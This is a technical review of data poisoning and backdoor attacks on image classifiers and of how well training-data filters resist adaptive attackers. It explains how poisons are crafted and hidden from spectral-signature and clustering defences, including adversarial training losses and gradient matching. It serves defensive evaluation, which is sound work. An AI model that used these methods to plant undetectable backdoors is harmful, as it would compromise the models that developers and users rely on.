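# Testing training-data filters against adaptive poisoning attacks

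## What a data filter assumes and what a test of it must specify

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters or inserts some of a machine-learning model's training examples, known as poisons, to change what the trained model does. Attackers have many opportunities to do this because developers gather training data from crowdworkers, customers and the open web, and sometimes anyone who creates a user account can contribute. A data filter, or sanitization defence, removes suspected poisons before the final model is trained. Most filters remove the examples that differ most from others with the same label. An attacker who knows this can try to make poisons that resemble the other examples, so a filter is worth relying on only if it still works against such an attacker.

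### Two ways to poison a classifier

In a backdoor attack, the model learns to give the attacker's chosen label to any input that carries a set pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took pictures of stop signs with a particular sticker on them, labelled them "speed limit", and added them to the training set of a US street-sign classifier. The trained model read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carried the sticker. Accuracy on signs without the sticker fell by less than 1%, so a user who checked the model on ordinary pictures would not have noticed the backdoor.

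In a targeted triggerless attack, the attacker picks one test image and tries to make the trained model misclassify it without altering the image. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this to a classifier that told dogs from fish. To get a particular fish image classified as a dog, they changed a photo of a dog too slightly for a person to notice, labeled it "dog", and added it to about 1,800 training images. One such photo was enough for each of the 1,099 targets they tried, and overall accuracy dropped by 0.2% on average.

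A picture of a dog can make a neural network misclassify a fish because of how networks classify images. Each hidden layer computes a list of numbers, the latent representation of the image at that layer. In the dog-and-fish network, the last hidden layer gives 2,048 numbers. The final layer draws a boundary through the space of these lists, with dogs on one side and fish on the other. Shafahi and colleagues searched for a poison image that was close to the dog photo in its pixels but close to the target fish in its latent representation. Training then rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, which put the poison on the dog side and the nearby fish with it. The set-up favoured the attacker because only the last layer was retrained, and it had more weights than there were training images, so it was bound to fit the poison. When all the layers were retrained, on a different set of images,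 the attack used 50 poisons per target and reached success rates of up to 60%.

The altered dog photo is a clean-label poison because it still looks correctly labelled to a person. A stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" is not one, since anyone who opens the file will see the mistake. An attacker using clean-label poisons doesn't need to control the labels and can just put the image online and wait for someone to scrape it and label it honestly. Filters work on numbers because these images can still have oddities that a statistical test can detect but a person cannot see.

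### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed a filter that is now a standard baseline.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset, poisons included.
2. For each class, run every training example with that label through the network, record its latent representation at a late layer, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction along which these centred representations vary most (the top singular vector, v).
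4. Give each example an outlier score: the square of its centred representation's component along v.
5. In each class, remove the examples with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times an upper bound on the number of poisons, which the defender has to supply.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The reasoning is that a trigger is a very reliable clue to the label, so training amplifies it. This shifts the poisons' representations together, away from the clean ones, and if the shift is large, it becomes the direction of greatest variation, v. Tran and colleagues proved a version of this. Let ε be the share of poisons in a class, let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average representations of its clean and poisoned examples, and suppose neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. If ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, some cut-off along v separates the two groups, with less than a share ε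 of each on the wrong side. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24σ apart when 1% is. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, and its constant is loose, but the guarantee still weakens as the attacker uses fewer poisons.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes, the filter left at most seven of 500 poisons in place in every run in the main results. The retrained models misclassified triggered images about as rarely as models trained without poisons. Scoring the raw pixels in the same way failed, so the filter depends on the learned representation. The filter also removes many clean images, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose and must discard images from all ten. If the defender assumes at most 250 poisons, the rule discards 375 images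 per class, which removes at least 3,500 of the 50,000 clean images.

### Activation clustering and simpler filters

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start by training a network on the suspect data and recording the last hidden layer's output for every example. They compress each output to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a few statistically independent signals. Then they split each class in two with k-means, which places two centres and assigns every example to the nearer one.

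K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender has to decide which cluster, if either, to remove. Chen and colleagues offer several tests. The most reliable in their experiments, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new model without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify that cluster. The defender keeps the cluster if the model gives most of the examples their existing label, and removes it if the model puts most of them in another class, as it would put stickered stop signs in the stop sign class. A test that needs less compute compares the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split roughly in half, 70 to 30 at worst, whereas a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. Chen and colleagues also tried the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, but some poisoned classes scored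 no higher than clean ones.

On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when applied to raw pixels. But all the poisoned examples in these experiments were mislabelled, and exclusionary reclassification depends on that. If the attacker stamps a trigger on genuine images of the target class, the new model may well assign them their existing label, and the defender will keep them.

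Outlier removal is an older and simpler kind of filter. One version discards the examples farthest from the centre of their class, and another discards those farthest from their nearest neighbours. Either can run on raw features or latent representations. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a nearest-neighbour filter for clean-label poisons designed to have a representation similar to a target's.

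### Where the assumptions give way

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in the latent representations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Spectral signatures also needs the distance between the groups to be large compared with the spread inside them, and a usable estimate of the number of poisons. Activation clustering also needs the main split in a poisoned class to be between poisoned and clean data, rather than a natural division such as tabby cats and black cats. Distance-based outlier removal needs poisons that lie far from the centre or from their neighbours.

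A filter's assumptions can fail. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on 800 images, including 100 poisons whose representations lay close to those of the clean images. The testers specified which class to search, and the filter flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisons, whereas flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17.

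How clearly the two groups separate also depends on the method. The 2021 overview gives a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where they do not separate well, yet Tran and colleagues' successful runs included single-pixel triggers. In their data, the groups overlapped when measured by the length of the representation and separated only along the top singular direction. One filter's failure is therefore weak evidence that another will fail. Tran and colleagues' method is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

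### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is a harder test of a filter than a set of known poisons. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define it as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, it has to be tested again. They studied inputs altered at test time to fool a trained model, not poisoned training data, but their results show why the definition matters. Of nine then recently published defences, they broke six completely and one partially, each under the conditions its own designers had set. They also note that an attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

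Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, had already tested adaptive attacks on simpler models. They attacked linear classifiers protected by five different filters, including both kinds of outlier removal described above. They placed their poisons close together, so that each had near neighbours, and searched only among points that the distance rules would accept. With 3% poison, the error of a spam detector rose from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters was used. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters. On a set of handwritten 1s and 7s, however, their first attack barely changed the error, so an attack's success depends on the data as well as the filter. Their attacker also aimed to raise the overall error rather than plant a backdoor.

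Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about activation clustering. They argued that such an attacker would have to make poisons resemble the target class under whatever architecture and settings the defender chose, and saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", though they asked for further work. They ran no attack to test this argument. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found such tests almost absent from 183 papers on backdoor defences.

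### What to fix before the test

A test against an adaptive attacker must specify a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, controls and wants. For a data filter, the most important part of the threat model is who trains the model that the filter inspects. In Gu et al.'s scenario, the attacker trains the model and hands it over. Tran et al. and Chen et al. instead assume a data-only attacker, who can alter some of the training data but has no control over training. An attacker who controls training can shape the model's latent representations directly, while a data-only attacker can influence them only through the training examples. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) defeats both Tran et al.'s and Chen et al.'s filters, but its attacker controls training. A filter that fails against such an attacker may still work against a data-only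 one.

The tester must also specify how many examples, or what share of them, the attacker may change. This is the poison budget. The tester also has to say whether the attacker may alter labels, and how far each image may move. The usual perturbation bound limits the change to any pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255; in one variant of the dog-and-fish experiment the bound was 2. The tester must also state what the attacker knows. Shafahi and colleagues let the attacker know the network and its weights but not the rest of the training data, whereas Koh and colleagues revealed the clean training set, the training procedure and even the test set. Athalye and colleagues advise revealing at least the architecture and the training algorithm, and not putting artificial limits on the attacker's computing power.

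A test must also define success, because "attack success rate" can refer to different counts. For a backdoor, it is usually the share of triggered test images to which one model gives the attacker's label. A triggerless attack has only one target per attempt, so the tester has to repeat the whole attack, including training, with many targets and count how often it works. A 60% success rate therefore means an unreliable backdoor in the first case, but an attack that fully succeeds on six targets in ten in the second.

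### Four measures of a filter

Qi and colleagues report four numbers for every filter they test:

- the share of poisons removed;
- the share of clean data lost;
- the retrained success rate, meaning the attack success rate of a new model trained on the filtered data;
- the clean accuracy of that new model on ordinary test examples.

The share of poisons a filter removes is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether enough remain to plant a backdoor. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 images, 200 are poisons, and 15 are enough to plant the backdoor. A filter removes 180 poisons (90%) and 490 clean images (5%). A model trained on the filtered data still learns the trigger from the 20 remaining poisons, and it gives the attacker's label to 85 of 100 test images that contain the trigger. If the attacker had used only 60 poisons, a worse filter that removed 80% of them would have left 12,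 too few to plant the backdoor.

Real results show the same mismatch. When Qi and colleagues ran spectral signatures against a clean-label backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the filter removed 94.4% of the poisons, but the attack still succeeded 40.8% of the time after retraining. Against another attack, whose trigger differs from image to image, the filter removed only 63.5% of the poisons, yet the success rate fell to 1.1%. These figures are averages over three runs, so a single bad run may account for much of the 40.8%. Even so, the share of poisons removed was a poor guide to whether the attack survived.

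A test should compare the retrained model's attack success rate with that of a model trained on clean data, since even an unpoisoned model makes mistakes. In one of the pairings that Tran and colleagues tested, a model trained on clean data gave the attacker's label to 8% of the triggered images. After filtering and retraining removed the backdoor, the rate was 8.3%.

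## Can an attacker make poisoned data look clean to the filter?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering can find poisons only if their latent representations differ from those of clean images. Tan and Shokri trained the model themselves so that it represented both kinds of image alike. Qi and colleagues later tried to get the same result by manipulating only the training data and leaving the defender to train the model.

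### Training a model to hide its poisons

Tan and Shokri's attacker starts with ordinary poisons, images that carry a trigger and a wrong label. The attacker then trains the classifier alongside a small second network, the discriminator, which takes an image's latent representation and predicts whether the image is poisoned. The classifier has to give the labels the attacker wants while making the discriminator's predictions as bad as possible. Its training minimises this loss:

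L(C(H(x)), y) − λ · L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

H is the part of the classifier that turns an image x into its latent representation, and C is the part that turns the representation into a label. The first term, L, is the usual classification loss. It is small when clean images get their true labels and poisoned images get the attacker's label, so minimizing it preserves both accuracy and the backdoor. In the second term, D is the discriminator, and B(x) is the correct answer: 1 for a poisoned image, 0 for a clean one. L_D is large when the discriminator is wrong, and because of the minus sign, the classifier lowers its loss by raising L_D. The weight λ sets how much fooling the discriminator counts relative to classifying images as intended. The discriminator meanwhile trains to make L_D small, so the classifier has to keep removing any differences the discriminator detects between poisoned and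 clean representations.

The loss does not depend on any particular filter. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the two sets of representations should have nearly the same distribution, and any filter that reads this layer would have little to detect. But a small discriminator can miss differences that a filter's statistics would catch, so the attack still needs testing against real filters.

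Tan and Shokri used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with two types of image-recognition network, DenseNet and VGG. They put a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images and gave those images the same target label. For the baseline, they trained each network normally on this data and ran the filters. Then they trained the network further with the combined loss and ran the filters again. Each time, they trained a new model on the filtered data and measured how often the attack succeeded on it. In the table, "ordinary" refers to the baseline network and "hiding" to the one trained with the combined loss.

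| Network and data | Poisons in target class | Left by spectral signatures (ordinary / hiding) | Retrained success, spectral signatures (ordinary / hiding) | Retrained success, activation clustering (ordinary / hiding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 2,241 | 37 / 1,406 | 1.1% / 97.3% | 1.7% / 76.4% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 1,844 | 27 / 1,263 | 0.0% / 89.9% | 0.0% / 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,241 | 54 / 1,050 | 1.5% / 97.3% | 1.9% / 96.2% |
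| VGG, GTSRB | 1,844 | 11 / 1,004 | 0.3% / 90.3% | 1.1% / 74.3% |

In three of the four tests, the filter left more poisons than random removal would have. On CIFAR-10, poisons made up 31% of the target class, so the filter removed 1.5 × 31% = 46.5% of the class. Removing that many images at random would have left about 1,199 of the 2,241 poisons. The filter left 1,406 with DenseNet and slightly fewer than 1,199 with VGG. On GTSRB, poisons made up 46% of the class, so the filter removed 69% of it. Random removal would have left about 570 poisons, but the filter left 1,263 and 1,004. Since the filter removes the images farthest from the class average along one direction, the poisons had probably ended up closer to the average than many clean images.

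The large number of poisons helps explain the high success rates after retraining. A filter that works no better than chance would still leave hundreds of them, and in Qi and colleagues' experiments an ordinary patch trigger needed only 150 poisons to reach 99.9% success.

Tan and Shokri also measured how well activation clustering's two clusters matched the real division into poisoned and clean images, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random one. The index was at least 0.979 for the ordinary models and between 0.0006 and 0.642 for the hiding ones. They then removed whichever cluster had the higher share of poisons, though a real defender could pick the wrong one. The 0.642 came from VGG on GTSRB, where much of the separation survived, but the backdoor still worked 74.3% of the time after retraining.

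### Who trained the model that the filter reads

These failures occur only when the attacker trained the model that the filter uses. The images are the same in the ordinary and hiding results, with the same white square and wrong labels, so a defender who trains a model on them in the normal way gets the ordinary results, in which both filters worked.

Tran and colleagues' procedure ends with training a new network, so anyone able to complete it could have trained the first one too. Even a defender who started with the attacker's model could run the filter again on the retrained model, whose representations the attacker has not shaped. This might well catch the remaining poisoned examples, but Tan and Shokri did not try it.

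The attack threatens anyone who receives a trained model along with its training data and uses that model to check the data, for example after paying another company to do the training. Tan and Shokri's baseline results suggest that the filters work against an attacker who controls only the data, but the poison in those tests was a white square with a wrong label, which is about the easiest case a filter could face.

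### Hiding poisons through the data alone

Qi and colleagues began with two explanations of why a network represents poisoned images differently from clean images of the attacker's target class. One, from Tran and colleagues, is that training amplifies the trigger. The other is that the network can fit the poisons with a separate rule. If the target class is "aeroplane", for example, the network can learn that the trigger means "aeroplane" and ignore the rest of the picture.

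An attacker can make poisoned data harder to detect by also adding the trigger to some extra images while leaving their labels correct. For example, some trucks with the trigger are labelled "aeroplane" and others are labelled "truck", so the network can't predict the label from the trigger alone. It has to combine the trigger with other details of the image, which makes the trigger's signal less dominant.

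These extra images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts faint or partial triggers in the training data and uses the full trigger only at test time, when it gives a stronger signal than any the network has learned to ignore. The training triggers also vary from image to image, which makes the poisoned images less likely to form a compact cluster.

Qi and colleagues built two versions of the attack. Adaptive-Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches. In the main experiment, each put 150 mislabelled poisons into CIFAR-10, along with 150 or 300 correctly labelled trigger images. For comparison, they ran six ordinary attacks with 150 poisons each. The defender trained a ResNet-20 from scratch every time.

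Qi and colleagues tested four filters. The two newer ones, SCAn and SPECTRE, were both published in 2021 and, like the older two, look for separate groups in the latent representations. SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which a few outliers cannot shift far, and removes images only from the most suspicious class. The test favoured the defender in some respects. Qi and colleagues gave the removal rules of spectral signatures and SPECTRE the true number of poisons, and where data augmentation (random flips and crops during training) changed a filter's result, they reported the result that was better for the defender.

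| Filter | Poisons removed, six ordinary attacks | Retrained success, six ordinary attacks | Adaptive-Blend: removed / retrained success | Adaptive-Patch: removed / retrained success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 1.1–96.4% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 10.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 1.1–95.3% | 0% / 76.0% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0.5–87.8% | 0% / 78.2% | 0% / 97.5% |
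| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 0.8–7.7% | 6.9% / 69.0% | 0% / 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisons in every ordinary attack but found almost none of the poisons in the adaptive attacks. Its results are the most informative because the other three filters already had trouble with ordinary attacks. Activation clustering, for instance, removed no poisons in two of the six ordinary attacks, so its failure against the adaptive attacks is weak evidence that those attacks hid the poisons.

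Further runs of Adaptive-Blend tested whether it needs both changes. When the attack left out the correctly labelled trigger images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisons, and the backdoor's success rate after retraining fell to 9.1%. When it kept those images but left out the weaker, varied triggers, the backdoor worked only 52.1% of the time before filtering and 32.5% after. Using few poisons was not enough by itself to evade SPECTRE, which still removed 84% of them when Qi and colleagues cut the ordinary blending attack to 50.

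### How complete the hiding is

Hiding the poison makes the attack less effective. With no filter, Adaptive-Blend succeeded on 76.5% of triggered images, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary attack it is based on. The attacker also has to keep the number of poisons small. At 1,000 mislabelled poisons, the filters began to find many more of them, because the trigger had become so common that the network learned a strong signal for it.

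Qi and colleagues used knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit the best straight boundary between poisoned and clean representations. Even with 150 poisons, the two groups were still distinct, though much closer together than in ordinary attacks. A defender doesn't know which images are poisoned and so can't use this method as a filter, but the remaining separation suggests that a better filter may be possible. Consistent with this, the spectral signatures filter removed 10% to 13% of the poisons and 4.5% of the clean images, which is two to three times better than chance but useless in practice. In Tan and Shokri's attack, where the attacker also controls training, the same filter usually did worse than chance. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data can make the two groups completely indistinguishable.

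The results also vary with the network and the data. On CIFAR-10, the spectral signatures filter removed 59.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons and 53.3% of the Adaptive-Patch poisons with VGG-16, but only about 3% with MobileNet-V2. On GTSRB, it removed 43.0% and 74.4% respectively, along with 18% to 25% of the clean data. Qi and colleagues don't report the attacks' success rates after retraining for these runs, so it is unclear whether the filter removed enough poisons to stop the backdoor.

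SPECTRE found none of the adaptive poisons on GTSRB, but it also missed every poison in three of the four ordinary attacks there, so the adaptive poisons may not have escaped by looking clean. Imagenette, which has ten classes of larger photographs, provides the clearest evidence from a second dataset that poisons can be made to look clean. SPECTRE removed all the poisons in both ordinary attacks on Imagenette and none in either adaptive attack.

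A backdoor that evades these filters may still be vulnerable to other defences. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the trained model and then trains the model to ignore it, cut Adaptive-Patch's success rate to 2.2% but left Adaptive-Blend's at 72.4%. The latent separability assumption holds for many known attacks, including three more that Qi and colleagues examined in an appendix, but defenders cannot rely on it against an attacker who is trying to break it.

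### Newer defences and the attacks adapted to them

Some designers of newer defences have tested them against attacks that hide representations. These tests provide stronger evidence when the attack was closely adapted to the new defence and not just to older filters.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that checks training labels with CLIP, a public model trained on images and their captions. The defence flags an image if CLIP gives its label a low probability, or if a model trained on the possibly poisoned dataset fits the image unusually well early in training. It then fine-tunes that model to keep what it learned from the images that look clean and unlearn what it learned from the flagged ones. Since CLIP never trained on the poisoned data, the attacker cannot use that data to change how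 CLIP scores labels.

Xu and colleagues built their adaptive test by adding two of Qi and colleagues' ideas, random pieces of the trigger and lower opacity, to a clean-label attack. After the defence, the attack succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. But they don't describe using correctly labelled images from other classes that also contain the trigger. Without such images, SPECTRE caught most of the Adaptive-Blend poisons. A second attack blended two classes in one image to confuse CLIP and succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. Neither attack optimised its poisons against CLIP's scores, although an attacker can download CLIP as easily as a defender can. The defence also needs images that CLIP can classify. CLIP was right on only 13.4% of photographs of house numbers, and one ordinary attack on that data still succeeded every time.

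In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the network with a small extra branch that tends to absorb the backdoor, then remove the branch, instead of filtering the data. One of the three attacks they designed against this defence alters each poison slightly so that its representation stays close to a clean image's. The attacker knows the architecture and the clean data but has to prepare the poisons on a separate model. The defence reduced this attack's success rate from 80.84% to 1.90%. Zhu and colleagues explain that the hiding transfers poorly to a model trained without the attacker's special loss, which is also the weakness of Tan and Shokri's attack.

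That explanation makes the result harder to interpret. The 80.84% appears to come from the attacker's own model, and Zhu and colleagues give no figure for an undefended model trained afresh on the same poisons. If the attack barely works on such a model, the defence contributed little to the result. The ten attacks in the main tests do not include Qi and colleagues' attacks, which are designed for a model that the defender trains. Two of the ten do put triggers on some images that keep their correct labels, and the defence cut the success rates of both to about 1% on CIFAR-10. The defence's extra branch had to be the right size, because the success rates stayed between 65% and 86% with a smaller or larger one.

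Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) test a closer adaptation in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Their method checks a trained model for a backdoor without access to its training data. For each class, it uses a few clean images to identify the class's normal features, then looks for some other feature that makes the model assign images to that class. An attacker who knows this would choose a trigger made of the class's normal features. Yang and colleagues built such an attack, using random pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog". At its strongest, the trigger resembled dog images almost as closely as dog images resembled one another, by the method's own measure. The method still detected the backdoor in 90% of trials at that strength, and in 96% to 100% at lower strengths.

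Correctly labelled trigger images reduced its detection rate more. Yang and colleagues added some to ordinary attacks to stop the trigger from working on classes that the attacker had not chosen. The detection rate fell from 96% to 70% for one patch trigger on CIFAR-10, and from 96% to 68% for a single-pixel trigger on GTSRB. Correctly labelled trigger images, the main ingredient in Qi and colleagues' method, therefore also weaken a defence that never sees the training data.

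An attacker may not need to know which defence is in use. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on models that predict numbers, such as house prices. The attacks use poisoned data optimised to damage the model while staying close to the clean data. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the existing defences tested left the model less accurate than it was with no defence.

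## Does the filter catch poisons that do not stand out?

Backdoor poisons share a trigger, which gives a filter something to find. Early targeted triggerless attacks left a different clue, because the poisons' latent representations all lay close to the target's, as in the dog-and-fish attack. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, tested filters against a stronger attack of this kind, on a network where only the last layer was retrained. With no defence, the attack succeeded in all 20 trials. Spectral signatures and activation clustering each stopped it every time with almost no loss of accuracy, though the testers had given the filters the exact number of poisons.

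*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching, an attack whose poisons do not need to resemble the target. The attack also works when the defender trains the whole network from scratch.

### How gradient matching works

A network learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights to lower its loss on the training images. Each training step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An attacker could cause the desired mistake by adding the target image to the training set with the wrong label, but anyone checking the labels would notice. Geiping and colleagues instead looked for correctly labelled images whose gradient points the same way as that of the mislabelled target.

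In their example, the target is a photo of an otter, and the attacker wants the model to call it a Labrador. The attacker takes real photos of Labradors, keeps their labels, and makes small pixel changes that minimise

B(Δ, θ) = 1 − ⟨g_target, g_poison⟩ / (‖g_target‖ · ‖g_poison‖)

Δ stands for the pixel changes and θ for the weights of a trained clean model. The vector g_target is the gradient of the loss on the otter photo with the label "Labrador", and g_poison is the sum of the gradients of the loss on the altered Labrador photos with their true labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. B depends only on the vectors' directions because gradient lengths vary greatly during training.

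The attack then takes effect when the defender trains the network normally. A training step that lowers the loss on the altered Labradors also lowers the loss on the otter labelled "Labrador", even though that pairing never appears in the data. The attacker needs to know the network's architecture, but not its starting weights or the order of the images.

Geiping and colleagues proved a limited version of this argument for plain gradient descent. The adversarial loss is the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and the alignment is the cosine between the gradient of that loss and the gradient for the whole training set. If the steps are small enough relative to the alignment, each one lowers the adversarial loss. If the alignment also stays above some fixed positive number from some point on, the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero. They call this lasting alignment their strongest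 assumption, since the attacker aligns the gradients at only one set of weights and training passes through many others. In a poisoned network that they measured, the average alignment stayed positive throughout, while in a clean one it was negative. But a gradient of zero does not guarantee a low loss, so only experiments can show that the attack works.

Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the images in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 8. They trained one ResNet-18 from scratch for each of ten targets, and the attack succeeded on eight of them.

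### The outlier test

Geiping and colleagues tested whether one outlier detector could find such poisons in CIFAR-10, averaging the results over six poisoned datasets. The attacker had altered 4% of the training images, about 2,000, changing each pixel value by up to 16. All of the altered images belonged to one class of 5,000, so 40% of that class was poison. When the detector removed 10% of the class, it caught 248 poisons, compared with the 200 that random removal would have caught. When it removed 20%, it caught 467, compared with 400 by chance.

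The larger removal left 1,533 poisons, at least 3% of the remaining training data. The attack probably still worked, because a 1% budget was enough for about 90% success in other CIFAR-10 tests with the same perturbation bound. However, Geiping and colleagues don't report a success rate after retraining on the filtered data, and the test covers only one detection method. It also used an unusually large budget. Two in five images were poisons, so the poisons were hardly outliers, and a filter might do better against the smaller budgets used in most of the paper.

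The attacker did not tailor the poisons to the filter either, yet they escaped it. An attacker who tried to hide them might leave even less to detect. Geiping and colleagues (2021) argue that any anomaly measure used to filter images can also be used to make poisons that score low on it.

Another experiment suggests roughly how many poisons a filter has to remove. Geiping and colleagues discarded half of a poisoned ImageNet training set at random, clean and poisoned images alike, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. With 70% discarded, it succeeded in 60% of runs. If these results carry over to filtering, catching half the poisons may not be enough to stop the attack. The outlier detector caught less than a quarter. The comparison is imperfect because random removal leaves the share of poisons in the data unchanged, whereas a useful filter lowers it.

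### Training with noise

Geiping and colleagues also tested differentially private training, which limits any one example's influence on the model by capping the size of the gradient at each step and adding random noise to it. They capped the gradient of each batch of images rather than of each image, which takes less computation but loses the usual formal guarantee.

On CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget, lowering the attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Geiping and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the noise level and applied the same cap and similar noise while preparing the poisons. This attack succeeded more often, so a defender who tested only the ordinary attack would have overestimated the protection. This was the paper's only test of an attack adapted to a defence, and the defence was not a filter.

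### Removing only the poisons that matter

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) questioned whether a defender has to find most of the poisons. They trained on different combinations of 500 gradient-matching poisons and found that about 40 of them (8%) were responsible for the attack's success. The other poisons failed without them. This is hard to reconcile with the random-removal results, since discarding half the data would on average discard half of the important poisons too. However, the two experiments used different datasets, and half of the important poisons may sometimes be enough for the attack to succeed.

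Their defence, EPIC, looks for the important poisons during training. As the network learns, the gradients of these poisons move away from those of the rest of their class, each along its own path, and become isolated. Every few passes through the data, EPIC picks a set of central examples in each class, assigns every other example to the one with the most similar gradient, and drops any central example that has no others assigned to it.

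Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman also report the success rates after retraining that *Witches' Brew* lacks. They used 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget and a perturbation bound of 8, and trained each model for 200 passes through the data.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.9% |
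| Differentially private training | 2% | 80.7% |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 2.3% | 92.5% |

Spectral signatures prevented more than three-quarters of the successful attacks, much better than the outlier test would suggest. The conditions were easier for a filter, with 10% of the class poisoned instead of 40%. When training lasted only 40 passes, the benefit was smaller, with attack success falling from 25% to 17%. The comparison also has no control with the same number of images removed at random, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

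EPIC's results are also hard to interpret. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested it against gradient matching. EPIC discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 images but only about 60 of the 500 poisons, whereas discarding that many images at random would have caught about 200. The attack's success rate still fell from 75–100% to 5–10%. Perhaps the 60 included most of the effective poisons, as EPIC's designers would expect, or perhaps losing so much data disrupted the attack in some other way.

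EPIC was never tested against an attack designed to defeat it. Its threat model allows the attacker to know the defence, but the gradient-matching poisons in the tests came from datasets that the attack's designers had already released. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman argue that an adaptive attacker would need important poisons with similar gradients, and that making them would take too much computation, but they ran no experiment to check this.

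### Did the other replies face an adapted attack?

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* does include a test against an adaptive attack. Its defence leaves the poisons in the data and trains the network to resist them. At each training step, it creates new poisons and teaches the network to classify both them and their targets correctly. Geiping and colleagues found that the attacker's best response was to train a model with the same defence and settings, then prepare the poisons on that model. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of 20 trials against an undefended network, but the adapted attack failed in all 20 against the defended one. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, but this is better evidence than a test with poisons that weren't adapted to the defence.

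*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) defends against poisoning by adding noise, part of it random, to the training images. It argues, without a test, that an attacker cannot prepare for all 2^p combinations of noise that are possible with p pixels and two noise values for each. But an attacker may not need to prepare for every combination. The *Witches' Brew* attacker drew fresh noise at each step of preparing poisons against differentially private training, which improved the attack.

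In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious claim. They prove that an effective attack must be detectable, whatever computing power the attacker has. Their test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on a poisoned version of that data. For a given input, each model produces a set of plausible labels, and the test flags the input as attacked if the two sets have no label in common.

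The proof covers only "effective" attacks. An attack counts as effective at a given input only if the attacker's label is the only plausible one under the poisoned model and is not plausible under the clean model, so the two models' sets of plausible labels cannot overlap. The guarantee therefore excludes attacks that change the model's answer less decisively. In the experiment on *Witches' Brew*, Esfandiari and colleagues trained 100 pairs of models, and the attack succeeded in 35% of them. The test missed 9% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 3% of clean ones. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the test, or filter the training set and train a new model. The method also requires a clean dataset for comparison.

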